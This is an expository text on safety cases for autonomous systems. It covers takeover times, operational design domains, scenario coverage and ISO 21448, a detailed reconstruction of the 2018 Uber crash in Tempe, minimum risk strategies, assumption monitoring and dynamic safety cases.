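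Other studies measure how long drivers take to resume control. The Engineer's *UK team flags importance of transition time for driverless cars* reports on simulator tests by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton of Southampton University, in which drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds when nothing was urgent. Eriksson and Stanton advise designers to plan for the whole range rather than the average. A safety case that used the average would underestimate how long slower drivers need.

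Regulators have still had to choose a time limit. According to *Regaining situational awareness as a user in charge*, a report published by the British government, the first approved self-driving feature of this kind requires the person in charge to take over within 10 seconds of a request. This doesn't directly contradict the 35 seconds, because the 10 seconds run from the request, while the car is still driving itself, and Merat and colleagues counted from when the automation switched off. A driver who meets the limit may therefore steer unsteadily for some time afterwards, although the warning could shorten that period.

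Reaction time is only part of the problem. Hawkins and colleagues list several other ways in which the assumption can fail:

- Monitoring is dull, and people are bad at it. An operator who rarely has to do anything will often miss the moment when they should.
- Operators lose skills that they seldom practise, yet handovers tend to come in difficult conditions that demand more skill than usual.
- An operator may misunderstand what the system is doing, override it when it is behaving safely, and make the situation worse.
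- If it is unclear who has control, the person and the system may each act on a wrong belief about what the other will do.

These problems make some obvious remedies less attractive. More frequent handovers would keep drivers in practice, but Merat and colleagues consider regular switch-offs impractical, and a car that hands back control every six minutes has few advantages over an ordinary one. Cameras can check where drivers are looking, but about half the drivers in the experiment had learned by the third switch-off to keep the automation running by facing the road. Facing the road is better than looking away, but drivers can do it while thinking about something else.

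A safety case that depends on takeover should therefore claim explicitly that operators can take over successfully, and support that claim with trials. Abeywickrama and colleagues list guarantees that operators can intervene when needed among the evidence an assurance case should contain. The trials should test how the slowest likely operators respond to an unexpected fault after a long uneventful period. They should also measure how often operators intervene when they shouldn't, since people who override at every opportunity would score well in a trial that contains only real emergencies.

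### Harm that doesn't need anyone nearby

Some systems, like the diagnostic network, cause harm through advice or data rather than movement. *Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments* (Preston, Sujan and Habli, 2025) reviews 22 safety projects, several of which involve such systems. One system recommends treatment for sepsis in intensive care, and another supports the Welsh ambulance service. A third detects wildfires from a satellite. If it misses a fire, people could be harmed even though they are all hundreds of kilometres from the satellite.

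A mobile robot can harm people by hitting them or by missing a fault that later causes an accident. One of the railway robots in Abeywickrama and colleagues' report inspects the axles of train wagons for small cracks. The operator could clear the yard during every inspection, and the safety case could show convincingly that the robot never touches anyone. But if the robot misses a crack, the axle may break weeks later under a moving train, far from the yard. The assumption that no one is near the robot would still be true, but it would do nothing to prevent this accident.

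To cover such harm, the writer of a safety case needs to know who receives each output, what they do with it, how soon, and whether anyone else checks it. Preston and colleagues found that only the ambulance project had used a method for studying the wider system of work, with interviews and observation of staff at work. Such a study can also show that a system changes where people are. Preston and colleagues give the example of autonomous technology in intensive care, which could take nurses away from the bedside. A robotics engineer might count keeping people out of a room as a safety measure, but a patient whose condition suddenly worsens needs someone there.

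## Assuming a limit on the complexity of the environment

The fourth common assumption is that a system's environment, apart from the position of people, is simple enough for developers to describe everything in it that matters for safety.

An operational domain model (ODM) describes the conditions that the safety case covers. For road vehicles, engineers usually call it the operational design domain (ODD). If the model excludes snow, the safety case needs no argument about braking on ice, but somebody has to keep the vehicle off the road when it snows, or the vehicle has to detect the snow itself.

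A system can operate outside the conditions in its model, as when a car built for dry roads drives into a snowstorm. It can also encounter something that nobody described while well within those conditions. The second case is harder to notice because every stated limit still holds.

### Capabilities, domain and scenarios

In SACE, the University of York guidance by Hawkins and colleagues, developers start by defining the system's operating context, which covers what the system does on its own, where it does it, and what may happen there. One of the guidance's examples is a robot that delivers small packages around an office.

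The robot's autonomous capabilities don't include loading and unloading, which a person does. The developers therefore don't have to show that the robot can grip a parcel, but they do rely on someone to load it safely. They usually have to define the capabilities and the domain together, because a robot that can't open doors can only work in an office where the doors are left open.

The domain model lists the elements of the office that could affect safety, such as walls, doors, furniture and people. It also has to include things unrelated to the robot's job that may still get in its way, like a window cleaner's ladder. Car developers can start from an existing list, and Hawkins and colleagues point to one from the American road safety regulator that draws on more than 50 sources.

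A scenario describes how a situation unfolds over time, as a sequence of scenes linked by actions and events. A scene is a snapshot, such as a corridor with a robot and a member of staff in it. In the guidance's example scenario, a robot and a person approach a right-angled corner from opposite directions. A list of elements would include the corridor and the person, but not the fact that the robot and the person can't see each other until they nearly meet.

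The developers then validate both descriptions. They check that the domain model has an appropriate scope and level of detail. Hawkins and colleagues recommend that people with varied experience review the scenarios, using simulations to make sure that everyone pictures the same events. Developers can also compare the scenarios with records from systems already in use. They often have to change the model as a result of validation, for example when tests show that the robot's sensors work poorly in sunlight.

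All this evidence supports a claim that the developers have "completely and correctly identified" the relevant scenarios. But according to the guidance, nobody can list every scenario for a complex, open environment such as an urban street, so the claim can't be literally true there. A reviewer should read it as a claim that the list is complete enough, and ask what counts as complete enough.

### Scenarios in scope that nobody has identified

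Hawkins and colleagues draw the problem as a set of overlapping regions. The largest contains every scenario that could occur in the real world, and the scenarios that people know about form a smaller region inside it. The boundary of the domain model cuts across both, so it takes in some scenarios that people know about and some that they don't. For the office robot, with invented examples:

| | Identified | Not identified |
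|---|---|---|
| In scope | A person and the robot meet at a blind corner | During a fire drill, the robot stops in the doorway that everyone needs |
| Out of scope | The robot reaches a staircase | Something happens on the roof that nobody has thought of |

The dangerous cell is at the top right. The safety case is meant to show that the robot is safe in this office on an ordinary working day, which includes the fire drill, but nobody has analysed the drill or done anything to reduce its risk. A scenario on the roof may be just as dangerous, but it is outside the scope of the safety case.

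Developers can shrink this region by searching more thoroughly or by narrowing the domain. Excluding fire drills from the model moves that scenario to the bottom row, but the drills still happen, so the exclusion is useful only if someone switches the robot off and moves it out of the way first. The guidance therefore also calls for resilience, meaning the system can adapt safely to events nobody planned for.

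Records from use can give a rough idea of how much is missing. A standard statistical estimate, named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing, uses the types of event that appear exactly once in a record. Suppose the robot logs 20,000 encounters, engineers sort them into types, and 40 types appear only once. The chance that the next encounter is of a new type is then about:

40 / 20,000 = 0.2%

At 100 encounters a day, the robot would meet something new about every five days. This estimate assumes that the office stays much the same, and it counts a new kind of trolley the same as a new way to hurt someone. It also depends on how finely the engineers sort the encounters.

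### How much detail to include

The office model has to specify what the doors and walls are made of. Many robots detect obstacles with lidar, a sensor that sends out laser light and times its reflection. Hawkins and colleagues point out that lidar may not detect a door of translucent material, such as some kinds of glass. If the model listed only "doors", testers could try the robot with a hundred wooden doors, count doors as covered, and miss this problem.

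The guidance gives a similar warning about a shuttle bus in a pedestrian area. The model needs separate entries for children and adults, not just one for "people", because the differences between them affect safety. A child is shorter, may disappear behind a parked bicycle, and is more likely to run after a ball.

Too little detail can also make a system less useful than it could safely be. *When and How Severely* (2026) tested how much sensor noise an AI driving model could tolerate in six scenarios. A single limit for all six was stricter than necessary in four of them. A developer who used that limit would have to stop the car in conditions it could handle.

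These examples all argue for more detail, but each added feature multiplies the number of cases. With ten features (lighting, floor surface, door material and so on) that take five values each, the number of combinations is:

5¹⁰ = 9,765,625

Adding an eleventh feature multiplies the number of tests by five, to 48,828,125. At one minute per simulated test, a single computer would need nearly 19 years to test ten features and 93 years to test eleven. A thousand computers could test ten features in a week, but they would need about 180,000 years to test twenty.

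Including the system's behaviour multiplies the number of combinations again. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026) combines the conditions in a car's design domain with 21 driving behaviours to generate families of test scenarios. Combining 21 behaviours with the ten features above would give about 205 million combinations. The paper also proposes labelling recordings from a fleet in the same way to find which combinations the cars have already met. This could show developers which combinations they have little evidence for, but only among the listed conditions and behaviours.

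### Testing pairs of values

Testers can avoid most of this work if they cover every pair of values rather than all 9.8 million full combinations. Ten features form 45 pairs, and each pair of features has 5 × 5 = 25 pairs of values, so there are 1,125 pairs of values to cover. Each test sets all ten features and therefore covers 45 pairs of values. At least 25 tests are necessary, and 45 well-chosen ones are enough.

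Pairwise testing will include any failure that depends on one feature or on two together. If the robot misses translucent doors in bright light, at least one test will combine the two. (The test still has to reveal the failure, which it may not do if the robot misses such doors only now and then.)

Tests can easily miss failures that need three conditions. Suppose the robot fails to detect a translucent door only in bright light and on a polished floor. Ten features form 120 groups of three, and each group has 125 combinations of values, for a total of 15,000. One test covers 120 of these combinations, so 45 tests cover at most 5,400, or 36%. A larger set of tests can cover all 15,000, but it can still miss failures that need four conditions.

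Testing more combinations doesn't reliably cover a value that is missing from the table. If the table leaves out door material, even all 9,765,625 tests may use wooden doors. A table of features also describes scenes better than scenarios, where the order of events matters. It can include "a person in the corridor", but the danger may depend on whether the person steps out before or after the robot starts to turn.

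### ISO 21448 and the unknown hazardous scenarios

Car makers have an international standard for hazards of this kind, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), usually called ISO 21448 or SOTIF. An older series, ISO 26262, covers faults, such as a broken sensor or a software bug, and assumes that the intended function is safe if the car carries it out correctly. ISO 21448 covers the hazards that arise when that assumption is wrong.

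ISO attributes such hazards to "functional insufficiencies", which are gaps in the specification or limits on what the technology can do. An insufficiency may do no harm for years until a "triggering condition" exposes it. In one of the standard's examples, an automatic braking system on a motorway mistakes a road sign for the vehicle in front and brakes. The system's object recognition was never accurate enough for that sign in those circumstances, although nothing in the car has broken.

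The standard covers misuse that developers can reasonably foresee, such as a driver who falls asleep while supervising the car. It excludes cyberattacks and deliberate abuse. A safety case that relies on the standard would therefore also need the assumption about isolation from networks or a separate argument about security.

ISO 21448 sorts scenarios into four areas by whether the developers know about them and whether they cause hazardous behaviour. Known hazardous scenarios form Area 2 and unknown hazardous scenarios form Area 3. Most of the work is moving scenarios out of Area 3 by discovering them, and then out of Area 2 by changing the system or restricting its use.

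This resembles the regions in SACE, but it treats "unknown" and "hazardous" as separate properties. An unknown scenario may be harmless, like a new colour of bin. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) also stresses that the size of an area in the standard's diagram represents the number of scenarios, not their risk. A developer could therefore remove a thousand rare scenarios from Area 3 but leave one that happens every week.

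Developers evaluate the risk of known scenarios one by one, but for unknown scenarios they have to rely on statistics. They set an acceptance criterion for the residual risk, such as a maximum accident rate, and test until they can argue that the system meets it. If the criterion allows one hazardous event from unknown scenarios per million kilometres, then by the rule of three they need about three million test kilometres without such an event, in conditions that match real use.

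The standard gives less help with measuring the remaining risk. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), a literature review, notes that the standard suggests 16 methods for evaluating residual risk but none for determining how many hazardous scenarios exist or how likely they are. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) finds that readers can interpret the term "hazardous event" in two ways, so two teams with the same recordings might count different numbers of events. ISO lists the standard as due for revision.

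Developers also have to keep checking after release. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) explains that this includes checking whether the estimate of residual risk at release was accurate. This is sensible because the estimate is a claim about scenarios that nobody had seen.

### Burton on uncertainty that no specification removes

The safety engineer Simon Burton has argued in several papers that care alone cannot resolve everything in Area 3. *Mind the gaps* (2020), by Burton, Habli and colleagues, describes a "semantic gap" between what people intend a system to do and what they manage to specify. The paper attributes this gap to the complexity and unpredictability of the environment, the complexity of the system, and the transfer of decisions from people to machines.

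A longer specification doesn't close this gap, because streets keep changing. New kinds of vehicle appear, and people respond to the system itself. If pedestrians learn that driverless cars always stop for them, some will start stepping out in front of the cars, which they didn't do when the developers recorded the street. The cars will then have made a once-accurate specification out of date. The system causes this change, unlike drift in inputs that would happen anyway, and the change would be hard to predict from any amount of earlier data.

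The instruction "drive safely near a school" is also difficult to turn into requirements, even if the school never changes. A human driver fills in the meaning from experience. Engineers have to choose speeds, distances and rules for giving way, and these requirements will leave out some of what they meant.

Burton responds by studying the safety argument itself. In *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023), Simon Burton and Benjamin Herd look for weak points in the assertions that the context is right, that the evidence is good, and that the evidence supports the conclusion. For the office robot, a reviewer might ask who decided that the list of door materials was complete, whether the test doors resembled the real ones, and whether success with the doors is evidence of success with glass partitions. Burton and Herd conclude that a robust argument needs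 both qualitative reasoning and quantitative evidence, and that developers have to keep refining it after deployment as new uncertainties emerge.

*Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) turns this idea into a process. It assumes that automated vehicles in open environments will inevitably be involved in incidents, and proposes a life cycle in which developers establish a baseline argument, let it evolve, and maintain it continuously.

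One objection to continually revising a safety argument is that developers never know when to release the product. ISO 21448 partly answers this by letting them release it once the residual risk meets a criterion they set beforehand. But the evidence that the risk meets this criterion includes an estimate of what the developers don't know, and Burton expects that to be the weakest part of the argument. It therefore seems wise to release a system first in a small domain, where a wrong estimate does less damage, and to enlarge the domain as the evidence improves.

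Iteration also has a drawback, since each software update may invalidate much of the evidence from earlier use. A reflective process helps most when it finds the weak assumption before an accident, and there was plenty of opportunity to do so before the accident in Tempe.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's self-driving division killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a road where there was no crossing. The NTSB, the American agency that investigates transport accidents, later reconstructed what the software had done.

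Uber had restricted its tests in the area to mapped routes, speeds of up to 45 mph, roads other than highways, and weather without heavy rain or snow. It allowed tests at night. The car was on a mapped route, on a dry road with street lights, at just under 45 mph, so it was within every limit Uber had set for its design domain. The software reported no sensor or system failures during the trip.

To predict where an object would go, the software assigned it a likely goal based on its type. For a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, the likely goal was to continue along the lane. The software assigned no goal to a pedestrian away from a crossing, because the design assumed that people would cross only at crossings. It could still predict that a pedestrian would cross elsewhere from the person's movement, but only if it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian.

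It never did. It changed its mind repeatedly about what the woman was, and each time it discarded the record of her earlier movement:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane next to the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
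| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The sensors tracked her for more than four seconds as she walked steadily across the road. But the software kept predicting that she would stand still or travel along the road, because those were the only paths it could predict for the kinds of object it classified her as. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was about 74 metres from the point of impact. It needed about 42 metres to stop within the software's limits on how hard and how suddenly it could brake, so it had room to stop, but the software had not predicted a collision.

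Uber's software detected the danger only 1.2 seconds before impact, then delayed braking for one second, as Uber had designed it to do out of concern about false alarms. After that second, the software could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limits, so it sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

Uber knew that pedestrians sometimes cross outside crosswalks. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and the NTSB found that the operators on board had occasionally met such pedestrians. Uber also trained its operators to expect them. Under ISO 21448, this was a known hazardous scenario (Area 2), but Uber had not changed the software in response. If operators had taken part in a review of the domain model, they would probably have raised the scenario within the first hour.

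There were also clues along the route that people might cross the road. The wide median had a brick pattern that looked like a footpath, beside signs that told people not to cross. The city later counted 66 pedestrians on that stretch in one day, although a nearby concert probably raised the number. The woman was crossing illegally, and the investigators thought drugs might have impaired her judgement. Neither fact excuses the developers, because a domain model has to describe how people behave, even when they break the law.

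The crash had other causes besides the faulty assumption. Uber relied on the operator to brake in an emergency, and she was watching a television show on her phone. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also criticised Uber's safety culture and the decision to switch off Volvo's own emergency braking during tests. In simulations by Volvo, that system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

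After the crash, Uber changed the software so that it could assign the goal of crossing the road to a pedestrian anywhere, and so that it kept an object's history when the object's classification changed. In Uber's own simulation, the new version recognised the woman at 88 metres and braked in time. Uber also reactivated Volvo's braking system and narrowed the domain by reducing the maximum test speed to 25 mph. A car's braking distance at 25 mph is less than a third of that at 45 mph, which also helps in unforeseen scenarios.

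## What happens when an assumption fails in operation

A car can still encounter a flood even if its domain model excludes floods, so the SACE template from Hawkins and colleagues has a separate claim about safety outside the operating context. Without that claim, a developer could make the safety case easier to argue by shrinking the domain until it excluded every difficult situation.

Hawkins and colleagues list six ways in which a system can operate autonomously outside its context. Conditions may change without warning, as in a flash flood. The boundary may be vague, so that a farm robot approved for rain but not snow has to decide when sleet becomes snow. The system may miss the boundary or notice it too late. It may notice in time but find nobody to take over, or hand over too slowly.

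Stage 7 of the guidance deals with the second claim. The developers first describe the conditions outside the domain and look for hazards there. For example, a drone that a storm has blown out to sea shouldn't land where it is. The developers then have to show that the system recognises the boundary, crosses it safely, and has a strategy that works outside the domain. Hawkins and colleagues accept that this analysis can only include conditions that somebody has imagined.

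### Recognising the boundary

A system's sensors often can't measure the exact quantity in the domain model, so developers use a proxy. A car with a rainfall limit might treat the rapid setting of its automatic wipers as the boundary. The proxy is acceptable if the wipers reach that setting at a rainfall below the limit.

Developers also add margins. A drone that can fly safely in winds below 15 km/h, with gusts of up to 20 km/h, might use a single limit of 12 km/h, so it will stay on the ground on some days when it could have flown safely. Some domains have gaps. If a tumour detector's training data covers only patients aged 40 to 45 and 65 to 85, a patient of 55 is outside its domain.

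The guidance asks developers to consider four cases: approaching the boundary from inside, crossing it, approaching it from outside, and re-entering. In each case, the system may recognise the boundary too early or too late. It may detect a boundary that isn't there or miss one that is. It may keep its conclusion for too long or not long enough.

One of the guidance's examples is a ship that steers itself where the channel is wide enough and otherwise hands control to its crew. The table gives invented examples of what could go wrong:

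| Case | Timing | Accuracy | Holding a state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approaching from inside | The crew gets the warning too late to prepare | A moored barge looks like a narrowing | The warning continues after the channel has widened |
| Crossing on the way out | The handover starts once the channel is already too narrow | The ship misses a sandbank and keeps steering | Control passes to the crew and straight back |
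| Approaching from outside | The crew prepares to hand over miles too early | A side basin looks like the wide channel ahead | The "ready" light flickers |
| Re-entering | The ship resumes steering too soon | Flooded fields look like navigable water | The crew steers for hours in a wide channel |

### Four states and the transitions between them

A system can be autonomous or not, and inside its domain or outside it, which gives four states:

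| | Inside the domain | Outside the domain |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | The main safety argument applies | Risk is higher, and the system should leave this state soon |
| Not autonomous | A person is in control, and autonomy may resume | A person is in control, and autonomy must stay off |

There are twelve possible transitions between these states. Hawkins and colleagues expect most of them to be safe if any handover succeeds in time. Two should never happen: the system starts operating autonomously outside its domain after a person had been in control, either inside or outside that domain. If a car starts driving itself in a flood, for example, there has been an error in detection or processing, whereas a sudden flood can catch even a well-designed car that is already driving itself.

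The ship shows how margins make transitions safer. All the figures here are illustrative. Suppose the safety case covers channels at least 200 metres wide, and the measured width can be wrong by 15 metres either way. The ship travels at 5 metres per second, and the crew needs two minutes from the start of a handover to gain full control. The ship covers 600 metres in that time. If the channel narrows by at most 5 metres in every 100, it could lose 30 metres of width before the crew is ready. The handover therefore has to start when the measured width falls to:

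200 + 15 + 30 = 245 metres

If it started at a reading of 200 metres, the crew might gain control in a channel only 155 metres wide.

The ship needs a higher threshold for resuming autonomy. If it also resumed at 245 metres, measurement errors alone could make control switch back and forth. A threshold of 275 metres prevents this, because a channel that measures 275 metres is at least 260 metres wide, and no reading in a channel that wide falls below 245.

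The developers could also require ten minutes of readings above 275 metres before autonomy resumes. Suppose wide stretches of 2 kilometres alternate with narrow stretches of 1 kilometre. The ship crosses each wide stretch in less than seven minutes, so the crew steers the whole way. With a five-minute minimum, autonomy would resume for the last 100 seconds of each wide stretch before the ship started handing control back to the crew, which is probably worse. With no minimum, the crew would have to take over every ten minutes. The ten-minute rule seems best here, provided the ship carries enough crew to steer all day.

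These margins depend on assumptions too. Hawkins and colleagues warn that sensor readings can drift as the sensors age, particularly in harsh environments such as the sea. If the error grew from 15 to 25 metres, the crew might not gain control until the channel had narrowed to 190 metres.

### Minimum risk strategies

A minimum risk strategy is what the system does to keep risk low once it is outside its operating context. Often the best strategy is to return to that context. A submersible that has sunk too deep can rise, and the ship may be able to choose a route with wider channels. A car can't change extreme weather, so it needs another strategy. A satellite that loses contact with the ground can enter a "safe mode", where it turns its solar panels to the sun, points its antenna at the Earth and listens for commands.

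Stopping is a natural strategy for a car, but it may not be safe if many cars stop at once, as they did during the San Francisco power cut. Developers therefore need to consider what happens if the whole fleet stops on the same evening.

Someone also has to decide how much risk may remain after the strategy is applied. Hawkins and colleagues point out that a car's engineers usually make this decision, while its passengers and other road users bear the risk. They ask developers to document and communicate the basis for the decision.

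Finally, the developers have to show that the system carries out the strategy. Ordinary tests are weak evidence, because the strategy has to work in the conditions the developers excluded. If they excluded snow because the car can't detect lane markings in it, a plan to pull over to the edge of the road may also depend on detecting those markings. They would have to test the plan in snow, perhaps on a closed track, or choose a plan that doesn't depend on lane markings.

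### Robots that check their own assumptions

In the Tempe crash, the car was inside its domain and the false assumption about pedestrians was in its software, so recognising the domain's boundary would not have prevented the crash. Developers can also have a system monitor the assumptions its own software depends on.

Gautam, Whiting and colleagues (2022) tried this in *A Method for Designing Autonomous Robots that Know Their Limits* with a simulated robot that finds its way through a maze to a charger, using an overhead camera. One program draws a map, another plans a path, and a third drives the wheels. The mapping program assumes, for example, that nothing else in the maze is the same blue as the robot. The designers wrote a checker for nearly every such assumption. Each checker reports at every time step whether its assumption seems to hold. They call the method assumption-alignment tracking.

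The robot uses these reports to predict when it will arrive. It first calculates how long the trip would take if every assumption held, allowing four seconds for each straight segment of the path, plus 1.2 times the path's length divided by the robot's top speed. For three segments with a total length of 60 metres and a top speed of 6 m/s, this gives:

4 × 3 + 1.2 × 60 / 6 = 24 seconds

The robot then finds the 15 moments in its past trips that most resemble the present one. If one of those trips took 2.5 times as long as expected, the robot predicts 60 seconds for this trip based on that match. It uses the 15 predictions to estimate the probability of arriving within the time limit.

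The team ran 41 simulations in each of four mazes, altering the camera image and the wheels' speed and direction. Trips with more violations per unit of time took longer, with correlations from 0.78 to 0.89. The simulator stopped every trip at 400 seconds, so some of the slowest would have taken longer. After learning from two mazes, the robot could tell likely successes from likely failures in the other two. Predictions based only on its progress were poor at first and improved later. The checkers gave useful predictions near the start, when a robot can still avoid trouble. Combining the two methods worked best.

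The checking and prediction took more than 2,700 lines of code, compared with 1,100 for the robot's behaviour. Even so, the designers did not check the assumption that the camera was in its expected position, because doing so was too difficult. One checker might still detect a tilted camera indirectly, because it tests whether the robot is approaching the charger at the expected rate. The robot also often misdiagnosed camera noise as a wheel fault, so an alarm is better evidence of a problem than of its cause.

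*Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment Using Assumption-Alignment Tracking* (Cao, Gautam and colleagues, 2023) later gave a longer account of the method. One weakness is that a robot in a completely new situation still finds 15 "nearest" past moments, however little they resemble the present. *Improving Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment via Meta-Assessment* (Cao, Crandall and Goodrich, 2023) added a second assessment of whether the first prediction is right, taking into account how closely those moments resemble the present. The same three researchers later used the tracking to generate explanations for people, in *Generating Explanations for Autonomous Robots using Assumption-Alignment Tracking* (2024).

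A robot relies on fewer assumptions in a maze than on a city street. Israelsen and Ahmed (2024), in *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, object that the number of assumptions behind a sophisticated system can be "staggeringly large", and that capturing them all is hard. The robot in *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2023) uses an alternative that doesn't need a list of assumptions. It compares its observations with its model's predictions, and reassesses its abilities when a statistical test shows that the two differ too much. This could detect the failure of an assumption that nobody wrote down, if the failure affects what the robot observes.

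General checks of this kind might have helped in Tempe. A check for unstable classifications, for example, could have raised an alarm seconds before Uber's software predicted a collision. Uber would still have had to decide how the car should respond, since some alarms would be false.

### Assumptions that no sensor can check

A car's sensors can measure rain, but they can't detect a false assumption that the test vehicle had the same brakes. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy (2023), in *Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems*, look for such assumptions in the safety case. Before deployment, analysts go through its claims and evidence and ask what could undermine each one in use. For each challenge, they specify what to monitor, how to judge the result, and what triggers a response. The monitor may be a sensor or a procedure for people to follow.

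| Assumption about a self-driving car | How its failure could come to light |
|---|---|
| Rain is lighter than the limit | The car reads its wiper sensor |
| The model is the one that testers approved | The car compares the file's hash with the approved one |
| The car misses very few objects | Analysts count missed detections across the fleet |
| The test vehicle represents the cars in service | An engineer reviews every report of a change to the vehicles |
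| The detection software has no dangerous errors | An engineer reviews bug reports |

The car can check the first two assumptions by itself, but not the third, because a car that misses a pedestrian has no record of the pedestrian. To check the third, analysts need a second source, such as another sensor or recordings that people review. Checking the last two depends on someone writing a report and someone else reading it.

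People usually check less often than sensors do, which leaves more time for harm. Suppose an assumption fails once in ten years on average, and someone checks it every six months and corrects any failure. A failure then lasts about three months on average, so the assumption is false about 2.5% of the time. With monthly checks, this drops to about 0.4%. These percentages are values of P(not A) in the earlier risk formula. If the yearly chance of harm is 0.1 while the assumption is false, monthly checks reduce the assumption's contribution to risk from 0.0025 to about 0.0004 a year. (This supposes that every check finds any failure, which is optimistic if the person doing it has 40 other boxes to tick.)

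Even a diligent inspector cannot verify some assumptions, such as the assumption that the domain model leaves out no dangerous scenario. For these, the developers have to limit the harm in advance, for example with a guard, a lower speed or a smaller fleet.

### Leveson's leading indicators

In *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators* (2015), Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, bases a monitoring programme on safety-related assumptions. She defines a leading indicator as a warning sign that such an assumption is broken or dangerously weak and that someone must act to prevent an accident. The programme covers both assumptions that were wrong from the start and those that have become wrong. She adapted the idea from a planning method that RAND developed for the US Army.

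Suppose the safety case for a warehouse robot assumes that no other firm's robots use the same aisles. Leveson's four kinds of response might look like this:

- A shaping action keeps the assumption true. The lease bars other tenants from bringing robots into the aisles.
- A hedging action prepares for its failure. The robot stops if it meets a moving machine it doesn't recognise.
- A signpost is a foreseeable change that triggers a planned response. If a new tenant moves in, engineers repeat the safety analysis.
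- Assumption checking looks for changes that nobody planned. A supervisor walks the aisles every month.

Each indicator needs a record of which assumption it concerns, how and when someone will check it, and what they will do if the assumption has failed. Leveson wants people to plan the action beforehand because they tend to explain away bad news. She cites the 1984 gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India. The plant had switched off the refrigeration for a toxic chemical and raised the temperature alarm's threshold to match, so the alarm could no longer give an early warning. An audit two years earlier had noted most of the practices that led directly to the accident, but the company didn't make sure they were corrected.

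Leveson also rejects the usual practice of ranking assumptions by how likely they are to fail, because such estimates are often badly wrong. She asks only whether an assumption could plausibly fail during the system's lifetime. This still requires some judgement of likelihood, as she partly concedes. For instance, she excludes a meteorite hitting an aircraft because it is too implausible. But it is much easier to defend the claim that a failure could happen than to defend a precise probability such as 0.003, and rough probabilities can still help to decide how often to check each assumption.

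One objection is that the list could become too long to use. NASA was collecting 600 safety measurements a month before it lost the space shuttle *Columbia*, and by Leveson's account none of them helped to predict the loss. When she and others later applied an early version of her approach to NASA's new safety organisation, they found 250 risks, but most didn't need continual monitoring because shaping and hedging actions could deal with them. In a trial of a related method at a drinking water plant, analysts identified 43 warning signs, 37 of them new to the plant, and its managers adopted 14. The method found signs that experienced staff considered useful, but the trial doesn't show whether watching for them prevents accidents.

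### Safety cases that change during use

If monitoring shows that an assumption has failed, somebody also has to correct the safety case. In *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance*, Denney, Pai and Habli (2015) proposed linking monitoring to the safety case, so that what happens in operation leads to changes in the argument. In *Dynamic Reasoning for Safety Assurance*, his slides on the paper, Habli describes a four-step cycle: identify what is uncertain in the safety case, monitor it, analyse the results, and respond by changing the system or the argument.

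*Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Denney, Menzies and Pai, 2023) notes the traditional objection that an argument that needs updating after operation was invalid to begin with. This is fair if the assumption was never true. But an assumption can also be true at approval and fail a year later, in which case the update accounts for what has changed since then.

Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, show how to measure such a change. They are particularly concerned with practical drift, in which operators gradually relax safety measures to improve performance, and the lack of accidents hides the growing risk. In their example, a neural network keeps a taxiing aircraft on the runway's centreline, and a safety function has to disengage the network when it can't see the markings. With illustrative figures, this function works in 24 of 32 tests, or 75%. Operators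 then allow the aircraft to stray further before the function acts, so that runways clear faster. Judged by the original requirement, it now fails on 4 of 10 occasions. The combined estimate is:

(24 + 6) / (32 + 10) ≈ 71%

The same four failures raise the estimated chance of obscured markings from 5% to 6.7%. Together, these changes increase the chance of running off the side of the runway by a factor of 1.49, from 1.6 to 2.4 in 100,000. The risk stays in the same official category, so a monitor that tracked only categories would show no change. If operators also delay emergency braking, the chance rises to 24 in 100,000, or 15 times the original, even if no aircraft has yet left the runway. Denney and Pai require failures to be judged against the original requirement, which prevents the mistake made at Bhopal of raising the alarm threshold as the danger increased.

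Combining new data with old can also weaken a warning. If the markings were obscured only 5% of the time, the chance of finding them obscured in four or more of ten observations would be about one in a thousand. Yet combining those ten observations with 200 earlier ones raises the estimate only modestly, to 6.7%. Analysts should therefore also test whether the new observations are compatible with the original assumption.

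Software can partly automate updates to the argument. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool for safety cases that rely on PRISM, a program that calculates probabilities from a mathematical model of a system. The paper applies it to a robot that measures radiation at four points in a nuclear store. When an engineer saves a change to the list of properties the robot must satisfy, the tool reruns PRISM and produces a new argument in GSN, with one claim for each property and PRISM's result for that property as evidence. This prevents copying errors and out-of-date results. Engineers still have to link the results of a second verification program by hand.

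The new argument is only as accurate as the model. One of the model's inputs is the chance that the robot enters a forbidden zone on any move. If an engineer sets this to 0.1%, the chance over four moves is about 0.4%. If a worn wheel raises the true figure to 1% per move, the chance over four moves rises to about 3.9%. The tool will still use 0.4% in its arguments until someone changes the input. Monitors on the robot could detect the difference, but Abeywickrama and colleagues leave them to future work.

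*Dynamic Assurance of Autonomous Systems through Ground Control Software* (Sljivo, Mavridou and colleagues, 2024) proposes connecting safety cases to systems in operation through the software that operators already use to monitor remote vehicles. Ten years after dynamic safety cases were first proposed, however, *Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots* (Buysse, Tloul and colleagues, 2025) reported that practical applications "remain scarce".

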